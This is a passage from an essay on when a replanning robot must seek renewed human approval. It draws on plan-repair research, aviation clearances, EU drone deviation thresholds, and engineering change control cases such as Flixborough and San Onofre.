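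This affects which repairs each algorithm can find. Suppose a task consists of actions a, b and c, and after b the robot finds that c is impossible. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can restart the task with another method, and the robot then does a, b, a′, b′, c′ in total. Rewrite rejects this repair because no method in its library produces the whole sequence. IPyHOPPER can find every repair that SHOPFixer can, and some others, while Rewrite can find some that neither can. In tests on three kinds of competition problem, Rewrite was often the slowest. SHOPFixer's use of causal links helped on larger problems, and the simpler IPyHOPPER could be faster on small ones.

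A local repair would leave the technician less to reread, just as Robust-TAMP's inserted steps would. But changing a small branch can still have large consequences, as the single action of fitting the suction gripper would.

Staying close to the agreed plan matters most where nobody can intervene. *Online plan modification in uncertain resource-constrained environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) presents a method designed for underwater vehicles that spend months at sea. Before the mission, the software prepares a plan fragment for each goal, such as collecting data at one survey site. During the mission, it adds fragments if there is battery and memory to spare. If the chance of completing the mission falls below a threshold the user has set, it removes low-priority goals.

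Harris and colleagues edit the plan partly because stakeholders approve the risks to the vehicle, people and the environment before the mission. An edited plan resembles the one they agreed to, whereas a plan written from scratch might not. The paper cites an earlier investigation into why operators have been slow to adopt adaptive planning, in which experts' largest concern was unpredictable behaviour, at 39.7 percent. In tests on modelled missions, the edited plans earned on average 93.2 percent as much reward per unit of battery as those of OPTIC, a leading planner for problems with more goals than resources. A loss of about 7 percent seems modest in return for a vehicle whose behaviour its operators can anticipate. But a plan that resembles the approved one can still carry different risks, because one added survey site could lie in a shipping lane.

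In a team, closeness can also mean leaving people's and robots' jobs alone. Chen and Deng (2026), in *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning*, describe a system for assembling timber frames with several robots and human workers. A vision-language model compares camera images with the design to work out which components are in place. The system keeps its plan until it detects a change that the robots didn't make, such as a worker installing a beam. It then chooses the workable plan with the lowest edit distance from the previous one:

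d = the number of components whose assigned robots have changed

The count covers only components that the team could install next both before and after the change. On a frame of 27 components, the system identified the state of the assembly with 97 percent accuracy and kept the work going in the scenarios that Chen and Deng tried. The rule avoids reassigning robots needlessly, which helps the people working beside them. But it would miss a great deal as a check on an approval, because a robot could use a different tool on every component and the distance would still be zero.

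### Promises as constraints

A new plan can stay close to the approved one and still fail the people relying on it. Suppose a colleague is waiting at the cold store to use R1 at three o'clock. If the robot follows all six steps but waits an hour for the corridor to clear, its action distance is zero, yet the colleague has no samples at three. Another route would have increased the action distance but got the robot there on time.

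Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, argue that planners should treat such promises as explicit constraints. They describe replanning as solving a new problem under constraints that the old plan has created. A planner may start afresh with no such constraints, it may have to keep the new plan similar to the old one, or it may have to honour commitments, which are conditions that others rely on. In the earlier rover example, one rover depends on a second to transmit its results to Earth, so the second has to keep that transmission in any new plan.

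The researchers tested whether keeping a new plan similar to the old one would also protect commitments. They generated 48 problems in a simulated warehouse, each with 1 to 12 packages to deliver. During the work, packages fell off their carriers, and forklifts and transports broke down. A commitment was any fact in the old plan that involved another agent, such as a forklift holding a particular package or a packager receiving one. The same planning program then replanned in three ways: as fast as possible, with the fewest dropped actions, or with the fewest broken commitments.

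The method that dropped the fewest actions generally broke the most commitments. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest two reasons. The few actions it drops may be the ones that created the commitments, and the actions it keeps may no longer fulfil them because the world has changed. The experiment used one invented warehouse and gave every commitment the same importance, so it doesn't establish how often a similar plan would break commitments in a laboratory. But it is good evidence against assuming that a similar plan fulfils the same commitments.

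The method makes each commitment a soft goal, which the planner may abandon for a penalty, because events can make some commitments impossible to keep. For approvals, a limit set by a person should instead be a hard constraint. If "handle only R1" were a soft goal, the planner could take R2 whenever the penalty was lower than the cost of searching for R1. If no plan satisfies the hard constraint, the robot has a clear reason to ask.

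Somebody also has to list the promises. In the warehouse, software could derive them from the old plan because they all took one of four standard forms. But the colleague waiting at the cold store isn't in the technician's six steps, so software couldn't derive a promise involving that colleague from those steps alone.

### Recording why each step is in the plan

A planner can at least record its own reasons. PRIAR, a system that Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, describe, stores an explanation of why a plan should work. Each entry, which they call a validation, has four parts: an effect, the step that produces it, the condition it satisfies, and the step that needs that condition. The starting state and the goal count as steps too. Two entries for the technician's plan would be:

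- "R1 is on the bench", from the starting state, satisfies "R1 is on the bench" for step 2.
- "R1 is on shelf 2", from step 5, satisfies "R1 is on shelf 2" for the goal.

When the situation changes, PRIAR checks these entries for three kinds of fault. A validation has failed if its effect no longer holds, for example because R1 is no longer on the bench. A validation is missing if a step or the goal requires something that nothing supplies. It is unnecessary if it no longer contributes to any goal, like the drive back to the dock when the robot no longer has to return there. PRIAR removes the unnecessary parts and adds tasks to supply whatever is missing or has failed. The planner then works out those tasks while changing the rest of the plan as little as possible. In tests with stacked blocks, this reduced the computation needed for planning by up to a factor of 10 to 100.

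Kambhampati and Hendler wanted to save planning effort, but the same record could help with approvals. The technician's screen could display "Nothing in the new plan puts R1 on shelf 2" instead of a distance of 4. It could show that the doorway is no longer clear in the trolley case, and that the padded gripper is no longer available in the gripper case. The empty corridor would produce no message, because step 1 still gets the robot to the bench. These messages show which of the plan's reasons no longer holds, and that is much closer to what the technician needs to know than a count.

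To reuse an old plan for a new problem, however, PRIAR first matches the objects in one with the objects in the other. If it matched R1 with R2 in both the plan and the goal, every entry could be consistent and the robot would still take the wrong samples. A check on an approval must therefore keep each object's identity fixed.

The record also covers only what the plan needs to work. The robot can drive past an occupied bench, so that detour breaks no validation. An engineer could add "nobody is at a bench on this route" as a condition of every drive. Kambhampati and Hendler distinguish conditions that the planner may bring about from "filter conditions", which it may only test. The empty bench should be a filter condition, because the robot should not clear its route by getting people to move. Even so, the technician may have chosen the north corridor for a reason that nobody entered, such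 as its smoother floor, and the software could not report that a new plan no longer satisfied that reason.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the laboratory sets a deviation threshold, a limit on how far the robot can depart from the approved plan without asking, of 1 m. A trolley makes the robot shift its path 0.8 m to the left, then a stack of boxes makes it shift another 0.8 m to the left, and the same thing happens three more times. If the software compares each new path only with the previous one, it allows all five shifts, and the robot ends up 4 m from the approved path.

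A series of n changes, each within a threshold t, can add up to a departure of n × t. The threshold limits each change but not the total, so a robot that replans often can end up with almost any plan.

Chen and Deng's edit distance can miss accumulated changes because it compares each plan with the one immediately before it. If five successive plans each reassign a different component, each plan scores 1, although five components have been reassigned in total. The underwater vehicles' software also edits its plan in sequence, so the plan could move away from the agreed plan one goal at a time. Neither system was built to enforce an approval, and comparing with the latest plan is reasonable for their purposes. The drift limit in Viam's motion service has a similar gap if, after each replan, the program measures the robot's drift from the new path.

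The remedy is to keep the approved plan and measure every new plan against it. The second shift then puts the robot 1.6 m from the approved path, and it has to ask for approval again. Adding up the size of every change would also detect the drift, but it would cause needless interruptions. A robot that moved 0.8 m to the left and back again would use up 1.6 m of its allowance even though it was back on the approved path.

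If the technician approves the path that departs by 1.6 m, that path becomes the new reference. Five such approvals in a row could still take the robot 8 m from where it was first meant to go, so the request for approval should show the original path beside the latest approved one.

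## How aviation handles departures from a clearance

Aviation has long had rules for when an aircraft may leave its approved route and who must agree to the change. These rules are needed because weather, traffic or a fault can make it impossible to keep to the route and altitude a controller has approved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that regulations have required pilots to comply with clearances, in similar terms, for many decades. European drone rules add numerical thresholds and continuous monitoring.

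### What a clearance permits

A clearance is a controller's permission for an aircraft to proceed under stated conditions in controlled airspace. Its purpose is to prevent collisions between known aircraft, according to *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* of the FAA's Aeronautical Information Manual for pilots. The controller bases it on the traffic and airport conditions known at the time. A clearance does not permit a pilot to break a rule, fly below a minimum altitude or fly unsafely, and the pilot in command remains responsible for the aircraft.

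A laboratory could limit its approvals in the same way. If the technician approves a plan in which the robot drives too fast through the north corridor, the laboratory's speed limit should still apply. The technician also can't take account of a trolley that arrives after the plan is approved.

The US rule on clearances, 14 CFR 91.123 (eCFR, *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*), prohibits a pilot from following a radar clearance that a controller gave to another aircraft, unless air traffic control authorises it. In a laboratory with two robots, a similar rule would stop one robot from taking over the other's errand under the same approval. That approval might not suit the second robot, which might be wider or have only a suction gripper.

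Clearances also mark where the pilot has a choice. Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, an annotated version of the FAA manual, gives the standard phrase, "at pilot's discretion". The pilot must carry out any action that the clearance doesn't mark as optional. This is close to the narrowest reading of the technician's "yes", with any exceptions written into the approval. If the technician doesn't mind which gripper the robot uses, the approval should specify "either gripper".

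### When a pilot may depart from a clearance

A pilot may deviate from a clearance under 91.123 in three cases:

- Air traffic control has amended the clearance.
- There is an emergency.
- The aircraft's collision-avoidance system has issued a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend, for example.

A pilot who is uncertain about a clearance must immediately ask for clarification rather than choose the most likely meaning. A robot approved to fetch "the rack" should also ask if it finds two racks on the bench, instead of taking whichever one its image search returns, as LIMP might.

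In an emergency, or after a resolution advisory, the pilot can depart from the clearance first but must notify air traffic control as soon as possible. Only a pilot who received priority in an emergency without breaking a rule must file a detailed report within 48 hours, and only if air traffic control requests it.

Acting first makes sense for a pilot because waiting for permission could lead to the collision that the clearance was meant to prevent. Similar cases for a robot might include swerving away from a person or lowering a rack that has begun to slip. A laboratory should list such cases in advance rather than rely on the planning model to identify emergencies. Robust-TAMP's model labels a correction urgent if a later step in the plan would otherwise go wrong. By that standard, moving a trolley that is against the cold-store door could be urgent, although the robot can safely ask first.

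Under the FAA manual, as Angle of Attack reproduces it, a pilot who has used emergency authority to depart from a clearance is to obtain an amended one. Canada has a different rule for collision avoidance. According to The Wise Pilot's *Compliance with Air Traffic Control Instructions and Clearances*, the pilot may deviate only as far as the manoeuvre requires, must inform air traffic control, and must return to the last clearance immediately afterwards.

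A laboratory could use both rules. A robot that has swerved around someone can rejoin its approved path if nothing else has changed. But if it has put R1 down on another team's bench because its gripper was failing, the approved plan no longer starts from the right place, and a person should approve the rest. The robot should report the departure in either case so that the technician learns, for example, that the corridor is busier than expected.

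### How a controller changes a clearance

FAA's *Section 2. Clearances*, part of the agency's order to controllers, gives four ways to amend a route. The technician's plan could use the same forms:

| What the controller does | Equivalent for the robot |
|---|---|
| States which part changes, then the change | "Change to step 1: use the south corridor." |
| States the change, then that the rest is unchanged | "Use the south corridor to the bench. The rest of the plan is unchanged." |
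| Sends the aircraft directly to a point on the old route | "Drive straight to the bench and continue from step 2." |
| Issues the entire route with the change in it | All six steps, with the new corridor in step 1 |

A pilot can tell from any of these what has happened to the rest of the route. LERa's rewritten list of actions doesn't show this, but software could compare it with the old list and present the result in one of the first two forms. The software should compare the two plans itself rather than rely on a description from the model that wrote the new one, because that description could list a step as unchanged after the model had replaced R1 with R2.

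An altitude restriction might require an aircraft to cross a certain point at 11,000 feet. When controllers amend a route or an altitude, they must restate all applicable altitude restrictions, and the latest clearance takes precedence over earlier ones. Under the FAA manual, if a controller changes or restates the altitude an aircraft must maintain and leaves out an earlier altitude restriction, the omission cancels that restriction.

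This convention works because controllers and pilots both know it. It would be dangerous for a robot, because a language model drafting a change to the technician's plan could easily omit "stay at least a metre from people", and the robot would then treat the drafting error as permission to drive closer. A robot's limits should stay in force until a person explicitly removes them.

The FAA order bars controllers from cancelling or amending the crossing altitudes and speed restrictions in an obstacle departure procedure, a published route that keeps departing aircraft clear of obstacles such as hills and masts. A laboratory could similarly let the technician change the corridor but reserve changes to the one-metre limit for the safety officer.

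Sometimes a pilot can't follow two instructions at the same time. In an example in *4-2-5. Route or Altitude Amendments*, from the same order, a controller clears an aircraft to cross the Gordonsville radio beacon at 11,000 feet and then tells the pilot to slow to 300 knots. The controller resolves the conflict by telling the pilot to cross at 11,000 feet first and then slow down. The order rules out "do the best you can" as a substitute for an amended clearance.

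This is another reason to make a robot's limits hard constraints, since a planner that weighs them against lateness may break one to arrive sooner. If the robot can't reach the cold store by three o'clock without passing within a metre of someone, it should report the conflict, and the technician could then let it arrive late.

Pilots also read back important parts of a clearance, such as altitudes, headings and runways, so that the controller can catch a misheard number. A robot that merely repeated the technician's approval would show only that it had received the message. A more useful readback would be generated from the plan the robot is about to carry out, such as "rack R1, padded gripper, shelf 2". If the software had already substituted R2, the readback would include R2 and the technician could notice the change.

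The FAA order requires controllers to relay clearances verbatim. This is a good reason to keep language models from paraphrasing a robot's change of plan for the technician. A model could easily summarize a change as "Move the rack by another route" and omit that it also replaces the gripper.

Controllers amend clearances whenever they consider it necessary to avoid a possible conflict between aircraft, and pilots may request a different one, as Angle of Attack explains. The technician should likewise be able to change an approved plan without waiting for the robot to encounter a problem.

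### Deviation thresholds for drones

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) applies to U-space zones, where drones may fly only with the support of certain digital services. A certified company, called a U-space service provider, authorises each flight. The consolidated text of February 2026 adds information security requirements but leaves the articles on deviations unchanged.

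Before each flight, the drone's operator submits a request that includes a 4D trajectory, which is the drone's planned path through space with times. The provider accepts the request only if the flight doesn't intersect any other authorised flight in space and time, subject to priority rules. When it accepts, it must state the permitted deviation thresholds (Article 10(2)(d)), so the operator knows before take-off how far the flight may depart from the plan. An operator who cannot keep within those thresholds must request a new authorisation (Article 6(7)).

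The regulation doesn't set the thresholds itself. National governments set them, because they depend on matters that providers don't control, such as traffic density and the acceptable level of risk. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommends a method in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for U-space* (2024), but no fixed distance in metres:

1. The operator describes the flight as one or more 4D volumes. Each is a block of airspace with a floor, a ceiling, sides, and times of entry and exit.
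2. The operator makes each volume large enough to contain the drone 95 percent of the time, allowing for wind, the drone's performance and the operator's skill.
3. The threshold adds a margin around each volume, in space and in time.
4. The provider checks the enlarged volumes against other authorised flights.
5. Governments refine the margins as they learn how drones use the airspace and how well they keep to their volumes.

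In the fourth step, the provider checks the space into which the drone may drift before it takes off, so the threshold allows drift only into space that has been checked. A laboratory that allows its robot to stray one metre from a path should likewise check a strip two metres wide, plus the width of the robot, for benches and doors. Otherwise the robot could shift by 0.8 m, remain within the threshold and still end up beside someone's chair.

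EASA's figure of 95 percent also determines when a drone has left its authorised airspace. The provider should confirm non-conformance when the drone has been outside the volume, including the margin, for more than 5 percent of the time. In other words:

time outside ÷ total time > 0.05

EASA adds that the provider should validate this over time but does not specify the period. If the period is a whole 20-minute flight, the drone may spend one minute (5 percent) outside the volume, long enough to travel 600 m at 10 metres per second. The guidance also varies on whether the 95 percent applies to the planned volume alone or to the volume with its margin.

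A percentage of time is a reasonable measure for drones, which gusts of wind can briefly push out of their volume, but it suits a laboratory robot badly. On a ten-minute errand, a 5 percent test would allow the robot up to 30 seconds within a metre of people, which is also more than enough time to put R2 on shelf 2. The percentage might suit small errors in following a corridor, but a single breach should count when the limit protects a person or identifies a rack.

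### Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

The regulation lets governments decide whether a U-space zone must have a conformance monitoring service. Where a zone has one, it alerts the operator when a drone violates its thresholds (Article 13). The provider also alerts nearby operators, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic services. EASA recommends that the operator receive the alert within five seconds in 99 percent of cases, and the provider may give an earlier warning when the drone approaches the edge of its volume.

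Alerting others nearby would be useful in a laboratory too. A robot's detour past an occupied bench affects the person working there more than the technician who approved the errand, but none of the replanning systems described earlier would notify the person at the bench.

The monitoring relies on position data from the operator or the drone's remote identification service, so a drone with a faulty position estimate could appear to be inside its volume when it is outside. Similarly, a robot that misreads R2's label as R1 could wrongly report to its monitor that it is carrying R1. A separate barcode reader at the cold-store door would be a better check than the robot's report.

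A drone can also lose its authorisation without deviating from it. Providers must continuously check authorised flights against new airspace restrictions and crewed aircraft, particularly those in an emergency, and update or withdraw authorisations where necessary (Article 10(10)). Similarly, somebody might sit down to work beside the north corridor after the technician has approved that route for the robot. The plan hasn't changed, so every measure of distance between plans would be zero. But if the technician approved the route because the corridor was empty, the reason for the approval no longer holds.

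Withdrawing an authorisation doesn't stop a drone. EASA explains that the operator has to end an active flight, and that providers have no authority to give instructions such as "climb" or "hold". Similarly, if a laboratory voided an approval only in its database, the robot would keep driving until its motion software received a stop command.

An operator may also request a change during the flight. If the change would conflict with another flight of equal or higher priority, the provider rejects it and the original authorisation remains valid. This rule is sensible for robots too, because a technician who refuses a detour hasn't necessarily cancelled the errand. The robot would still have permission to use the north corridor, even if it had to wait for the corridor to reopen.

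EASA recommends keeping the same authorisation number if the provider accepts the change. A laboratory that used one number per errand would also need to record which version of the plan a person approved, as it would with Viam's execution identifier.

EASA's guidance describes flight authorisations as accepted, activated, withdrawn or ended. ASTM F3548-21, an industry standard that EASA suggests for exchanges between providers, also has two states for flights in trouble. A flight is nonconforming if the drone is temporarily outside its volumes but the operator expects to recover. It is contingent if the drone can no longer be expected to return to its plan, and a contingent flight can only end.

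This distinction would help a laboratory decide how much of an approval to void. If someone nudges the robot half a metre beyond its threshold, its permission to continue could lapse until it returns to the path. If R1 has fallen and spilled, returning to the path doesn't restore the conditions of the approval, so the errand should end and any further work should need a new approval.

### Permissions that expire

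At an airport without a control tower, a controller may give a clearance with a void time. If the aircraft isn't airborne by that time, the clearance lapses, and the pilot must tell air traffic control what they intend to do. If the pilot hasn't made contact within 30 minutes after the void time, air traffic control treats the aircraft as overdue and begins search and rescue procedures. Without a void time, the controller might have to keep airspace free indefinitely for an aircraft still on the ground.

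A robot can have a similar delay. The technician might approve the errand at 9:00, and the robot might then charge until noon. By then somebody could have moved R1 or started work beside the route. A latest start time would prevent the robot from using an approval that old, but it wouldn't help if somebody moved R1 at 9:01.

The drone rules add a check just before departure. When the operator is ready, they ask the provider to activate the authorisation. EASA recommends that the provider then check for new airspace restrictions, higher-priority flights and nearby aircraft, and compare the weather with any limits. The ASTM standard requires confirmation within five seconds in 95 percent of cases, so the check need not cause much delay. If the operator never requests activation, the provider should withdraw the authorisation once the latest start time and any time margin have passed.

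The authorisation also has a time limit. EASA treats a drone still in the air after that limit as non-conforming, even if it is exactly on its path, because the flight may no longer be free of conflicts. The robot that waited an hour for a corridor to clear had an action distance of zero, but it would have had to ask again if its approval had included a latest finishing time.

### What carries over to a robot

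Aviation's rules bear on the technician's four changes to very different degrees:

| Change | Closest aviation rule | What the laboratory still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the occupied bench | A deviation threshold or an amended route | How to account for people whose movements nobody has planned |
| Move the trolley | None, since a clearance lets an aircraft proceed but not move obstacles | Which objects the robot may move |
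| Take R2 in place of R1 | None, since a drone's flight request doesn't list its cargo | Whether one object can replace another |
| Use the suction gripper | The drone's configuration must match its authorisation | Which changes of equipment matter |

The rules for paths are the most useful, but they depend on knowing where everyone else will be. A U-space provider can compare a drone's volumes with other authorised flights because the operators of those flights have submitted requests too. People in a laboratory don't submit their movements, so the robot can check its path against walls and benches in advance, but it has to detect people as it moves and apply the one-metre limit to where they are.

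These rules contain much less about objects. A drone could collect the wrong parcel and still follow its authorised trajectory exactly and comply with every threshold. EASA lists loss of payload among the events operators may plan for, but that doesn't help identify the right payload. U-space authorisation was designed to keep flights apart, and other rules govern what aircraft may carry. For the technician, though, the purpose of the errand is to deliver the right samples.

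Under the drone rules, a flight request normally includes the drone's unique serial number, and EASA recommends that operators keep the drone's configuration consistent with the accepted authorisation. A laboratory could similarly record the robot and gripper for each errand. The record would show that the suction gripper is different, but someone would still have to judge whether it can hold R1 safely.

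Pilots and controllers also train for this work and use standard phrases. They know what "at pilot's discretion" permits and what an omitted altitude restriction means. The technician may have learned to use the robot in an afternoon and may be running an experiment when its request arrives. The request therefore has to state explicitly things a controller could leave unsaid.

Some requests can be approved without a trained person. EASA allows a provider to approve a flight automatically if acceptance depends only on the information in the request. A laboratory could also approve a new path through an empty corridor automatically, by checking it against a map and a list of closed areas. It could not approve R2 this way, because a path does not show which samples the technician needs.

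## How engineering change control decides which changes need sign-off

Aviation's rules are little help when a robot replaces one object or gripper with another. Engineers make similar decisions when someone wants to change a weapon, chemical plant or nuclear reactor whose design a customer or regulator has already approved. They can't fully review every new screw, so they require sign-off only for some changes, depending on what each change would do.

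### Major and minor changes

Engineers call this discipline configuration management. It begins with a baseline, a product description that the customer has approved. For the technician's robot, the baseline would be the approved plan. Anyone who wants to change the baseline submits an engineering change proposal. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an older US Department of Defense handbook, describes this proposal as the tool for changing a product's agreed performance requirements and documents.

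Broadly, a change is major if it affects the product's form (its shape, size or weight), its fit with other parts, its function or its safety. Otherwise it is minor, however long the edit. Changing one digit on a drawing is a major change if it replaces an 8 mm bolt with a 6 mm bolt that is too weak. Retyping a whole manual in a larger font is minor because it doesn't affect the product. A count of changed items, like Fox and colleagues' count of changed actions, would rank the manual as the bigger change.

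Defence contracts used to class engineering changes as Class I or Class II. *Change Control*, a US Air Force process document, switched to "major" and "minor" in 2019 after a new edition of the industry standard, EIA-649C. EIA-649-1, the related standard for defence contracts, uses both terms, but according to the Department of Defense's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1*, it lacked a definition of a major change that would work in a contract, so the department supplied one. A definition in the department's handbook, *Configuration Management Guidance*, wouldn't have been enough, because nobody can cite the handbook as a requirement. A laboratory would leave the same gap if it told a planning model to ask about "major" changes without defining them.

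Sometimes a supplier needs to depart from the baseline without changing it. If the supplier runs out of the specified bolt, the customer might accept ten units with a different bolt but not want that bolt in later units. The supplier then requests a variance that covers only those ten. *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2015) lists separate forms for engineering change proposals and variances.

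A laboratory should also distinguish temporary permissions from changes to the plan. If the technician lets the robot use the south corridor while the north one is closed, that permission should end when the north corridor reopens. The plan on file should still specify the north corridor.

Someone also has to classify each change. Under an older defence standard, *MIL STD- Configuration Control*, the originator does this before preparing the proposal and submitting it to the government. The originator usually knows the change best, but may want to call it minor to avoid a longer review. For a robot, the originator is the planning model, which has no deadline to meet but can still misclassify a change by misreading a label.

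### Replacement in kind

Chemical plants in the United States use a simpler test for spare parts. An Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers who handle highly hazardous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing changes to their chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. The rule exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification".

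Suppose the specification for a pump gives a flow rate, a pressure rating and a seal material. Another manufacturer's pump that meets all three is a replacement in kind, and a fitter can install it without the change procedure. The original manufacturer's pump with a different seal material is a change, even if it looks identical. The employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Before restarting the process, the employer must inform and train the people whose work the change affects.

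The test is quick because the engineer who wrote the specification already decided which properties matter. If the engineer left out the seal material, a pump with the wrong seal would pass. The technician's errand has the same weakness. If the specification for R1 gives only the rack's size and number of slots, R2 satisfies it even if it holds somebody else's samples.

### The Flixborough bypass

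On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough in England. Workers had removed one of a row of reactors and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The official inquiry concluded that this pipe had ruptured, according to the government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (1975). The dog-leg pipe, 20 inches in diameter, ran between two expansion bellows, which are flexible sections that allow for movement, and didn't have enough support. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped at high pressure and temperature, and the vapour cloud ignited.

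The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On* estimates that 10 to 15 tonnes of cyclohexane escaped. All 18 people in the control room and ten other operators died. The explosion damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories, according to the University of Michigan's *Flixborough Disaster* (2021), and more people would have died on a weekday.

The plant's staff had sketched the bypass in chalk on the workshop floor and installed it without a safety review. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, they made only limited calculations and didn't analyse the combined shape of the pipe and bellows. HSE, the UK safety regulator, lists the lack of a pressure test on the installed pipework as a failing in *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*.

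The bypass would have looked harmless on a flow diagram, because liquid still flowed from one reactor to the next. A record of the plan's reasons, like the one Kambhampati and Hendler's planner keeps, would also have shown that every step had what it needed. The danger came from the forces on the pipe, which neither description includes.

A replacement-in-kind test would have sent the bypass for review, because the bypass replaced a reactor and could not have met the reactor's design specification. Being temporary didn't make it safer. Similarly, briefly putting rack R1 on the edge of a bench might look like a small addition to a robot's plan, but the rack could fall while it is there.

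### The eight criteria for nuclear plants

A rule called 10 CFR 50.59 lets US nuclear operators make some changes to their plants without prior approval. The baseline for judging a change is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, sets out its limits and analyses possible accidents. eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, which contains the rule, defines "change" to include an addition or removal that affects what a part is designed to do, how the operator controls it or the analysis that shows it will work.

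The operator must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making any change that requires an amendment to the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. It can make other changes without one. The criteria fall into five groups, and a laboratory could apply similar criteria to a robot's new plan.

| What the criteria test | The operator needs an amendment if the change would | A similar question about the robot |
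|---|---|---|
| More frequent accidents (i and ii) | Cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, or the likelihood of a malfunction, that the report has evaluated | Is the robot more likely to drop the rack? |
| Worse consequences (iii and iv) | Cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident or malfunction | If the rack falls, will it now fall beside someone? |
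| New kinds of accident (v and vi) | Make possible a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result | Could the robot now spill a flask that wasn't part of the errand? |
| Weakened barriers (vii) | Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Would the robot break or change a fixed limit, such as a metre from people? |
| Changed methods of analysis (viii) | Depart from the method the report uses to show that the plant is safe | Would the software now judge distance in an untested way? |

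Frequency and consequences have separate criteria, so the operator can't offset an increase in one with a decrease in the other. If a change halves the frequency of an accident but makes it 50 percent worse, the expected harm falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its previous level, but the change still needs an amendment. This makes sense for approvals, because a person who accepted a small risk of a broken rack hasn't necessarily accepted an even smaller risk of an injury.

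The test for new kinds of accident depends on a list of accidents somebody has already considered. A nuclear plant has one in its safety report, but the technician's six steps include no such list. For a short errand, the list might fill half a page: the robot drops the rack, hits someone, delivers the wrong samples or leaves the cold store open. A plan that moves a trolley with a flask on it would then stand out, because no accident on the list involves a flask.

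The eighth criterion covers changes to the methods used to analyze a plant's safety, even if the plant itself stays the same. An operator may alter part of a method without sign-off if the results are essentially the same or more conservative. It may switch to another method without sign-off only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended application. Similarly, a laboratory might replace the model that checks its robot's work without changing the plan. Such models differ widely in accuracy, as Guo and colleagues found, so the replacement could change which plans pass.

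Under one test in another US reactor rule, 10 CFR 53.1550 (reproduced by CustomsMobile), a change must not reduce defence in depth by more than a minimal amount. Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards. This test would suit robots too, because a new plan that relies on the camera alone after a bumper sensor fails might pass every other question on the list.

The text of 50.59 doesn't give a number for "minimal", and small increases can build up because each evaluation compares the change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes. If ten changes in a row each raised the frequency of an accident by 5 percent, the total increase would be 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The robot's path that shifts by 0.8 m at a time has the same problem. The fixed limits in the seventh criterion don't move in this way, because altering one requires an amendment. This is another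 reason to give a robot some fixed limits as well as a deviation threshold.

The rule was stricter until 1999, when the NRC relaxed the criteria to allow minimal increases. Industry guidance on the NRC's website describes how, under the stricter rule, operators applied for amendments for many changes with little or no effect on the plant, and withdrew some beneficial changes once they learned they would need an amendment. Similarly, if a laboratory required fresh approval for every errand whenever a robot got a new gripper pad, its staff might keep using a worn one.

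Operators first screen changes to decide which need a full written evaluation against the eight criteria. A typical reactor has about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), so only about 1 percent of screenings lead to an evaluation. The rule requires operators to keep the evaluations and report a summary of each at least every 24 months, but it doesn't require records of changes that they screened out. Outsiders therefore have less chance of checking screening decisions than evaluations, even though screening settles nearly every case.

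### San Onofre and who classifies the change

The San Onofre plant in California shows what can happen when an operator classifies its own change. Southern California Edison wanted new steam generators for the plant's two reactors, which it expected to cost about $680 million. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of tubes, and its heat makes steam for the turbines. The tubes also help keep radioactive material inside the plant.

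Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would replace the generators under 50.59, without a licence amendment. The new generators were the same height as the old ones but had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more. Edison also listed a different tube alloy and a new design for the bars that limit vibration.

A critical report by Fairewinds, published by the campaign group Friends of the Earth, quotes an article that calls the use of 50.59 the "major premise" of the project. Fairewinds opposed Edison, but the dates also suggest that Edison settled on the classification early. The version of the supporting evaluation on file dates from September 2009, the month installation began, and it made minor corrections to an earlier version.

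Edison's screening selected three changes for evaluation, all of them to methods of analysis. Edison marked the first seven evaluation criteria "N/A", because they apply to physical changes, and answered "no" to the eighth. It never applied the criteria about more frequent or more serious accidents to the extra tubes and the new bars.

One of the three matters was a switch between stress-analysis programs, from ANSYS to ABAQUS. Edison reported that the programs' results were within 1 percent of each other and treated the switch as a change to part of the existing method.

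In January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after about 11 months of operation, and the operators shut the reactor down. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests. NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), the report of its inspection team, found that the tubes had vibrated and rubbed against each other. Errors in modelling the flow of steam and water had left the design without enough margin to prevent this. The estimated public dose from the leak was tiny, 0.0000452 millirem, but Edison closed both reactors for good in 2013.

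The inspection team nevertheless concluded that Edison had properly reviewed the major design changes under 50.59. Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report* highlights this finding in its account of Edison's response and adds that such changes are common in replacement generators.

The team left open whether the switch to ABAQUS had required an amendment. It regarded ABAQUS as a different method, and Edison's evaluation didn't mention whether the NRC had approved it for this application. In November 2012, the NRC decided that the switch hadn't required an amendment because it had approved ABAQUS for similar applications at other plants, but it recorded a minor violation for Edison's inadequate explanation. A year later it issued a more serious violation, of low to moderate safety significance, because Edison had failed to verify the design.

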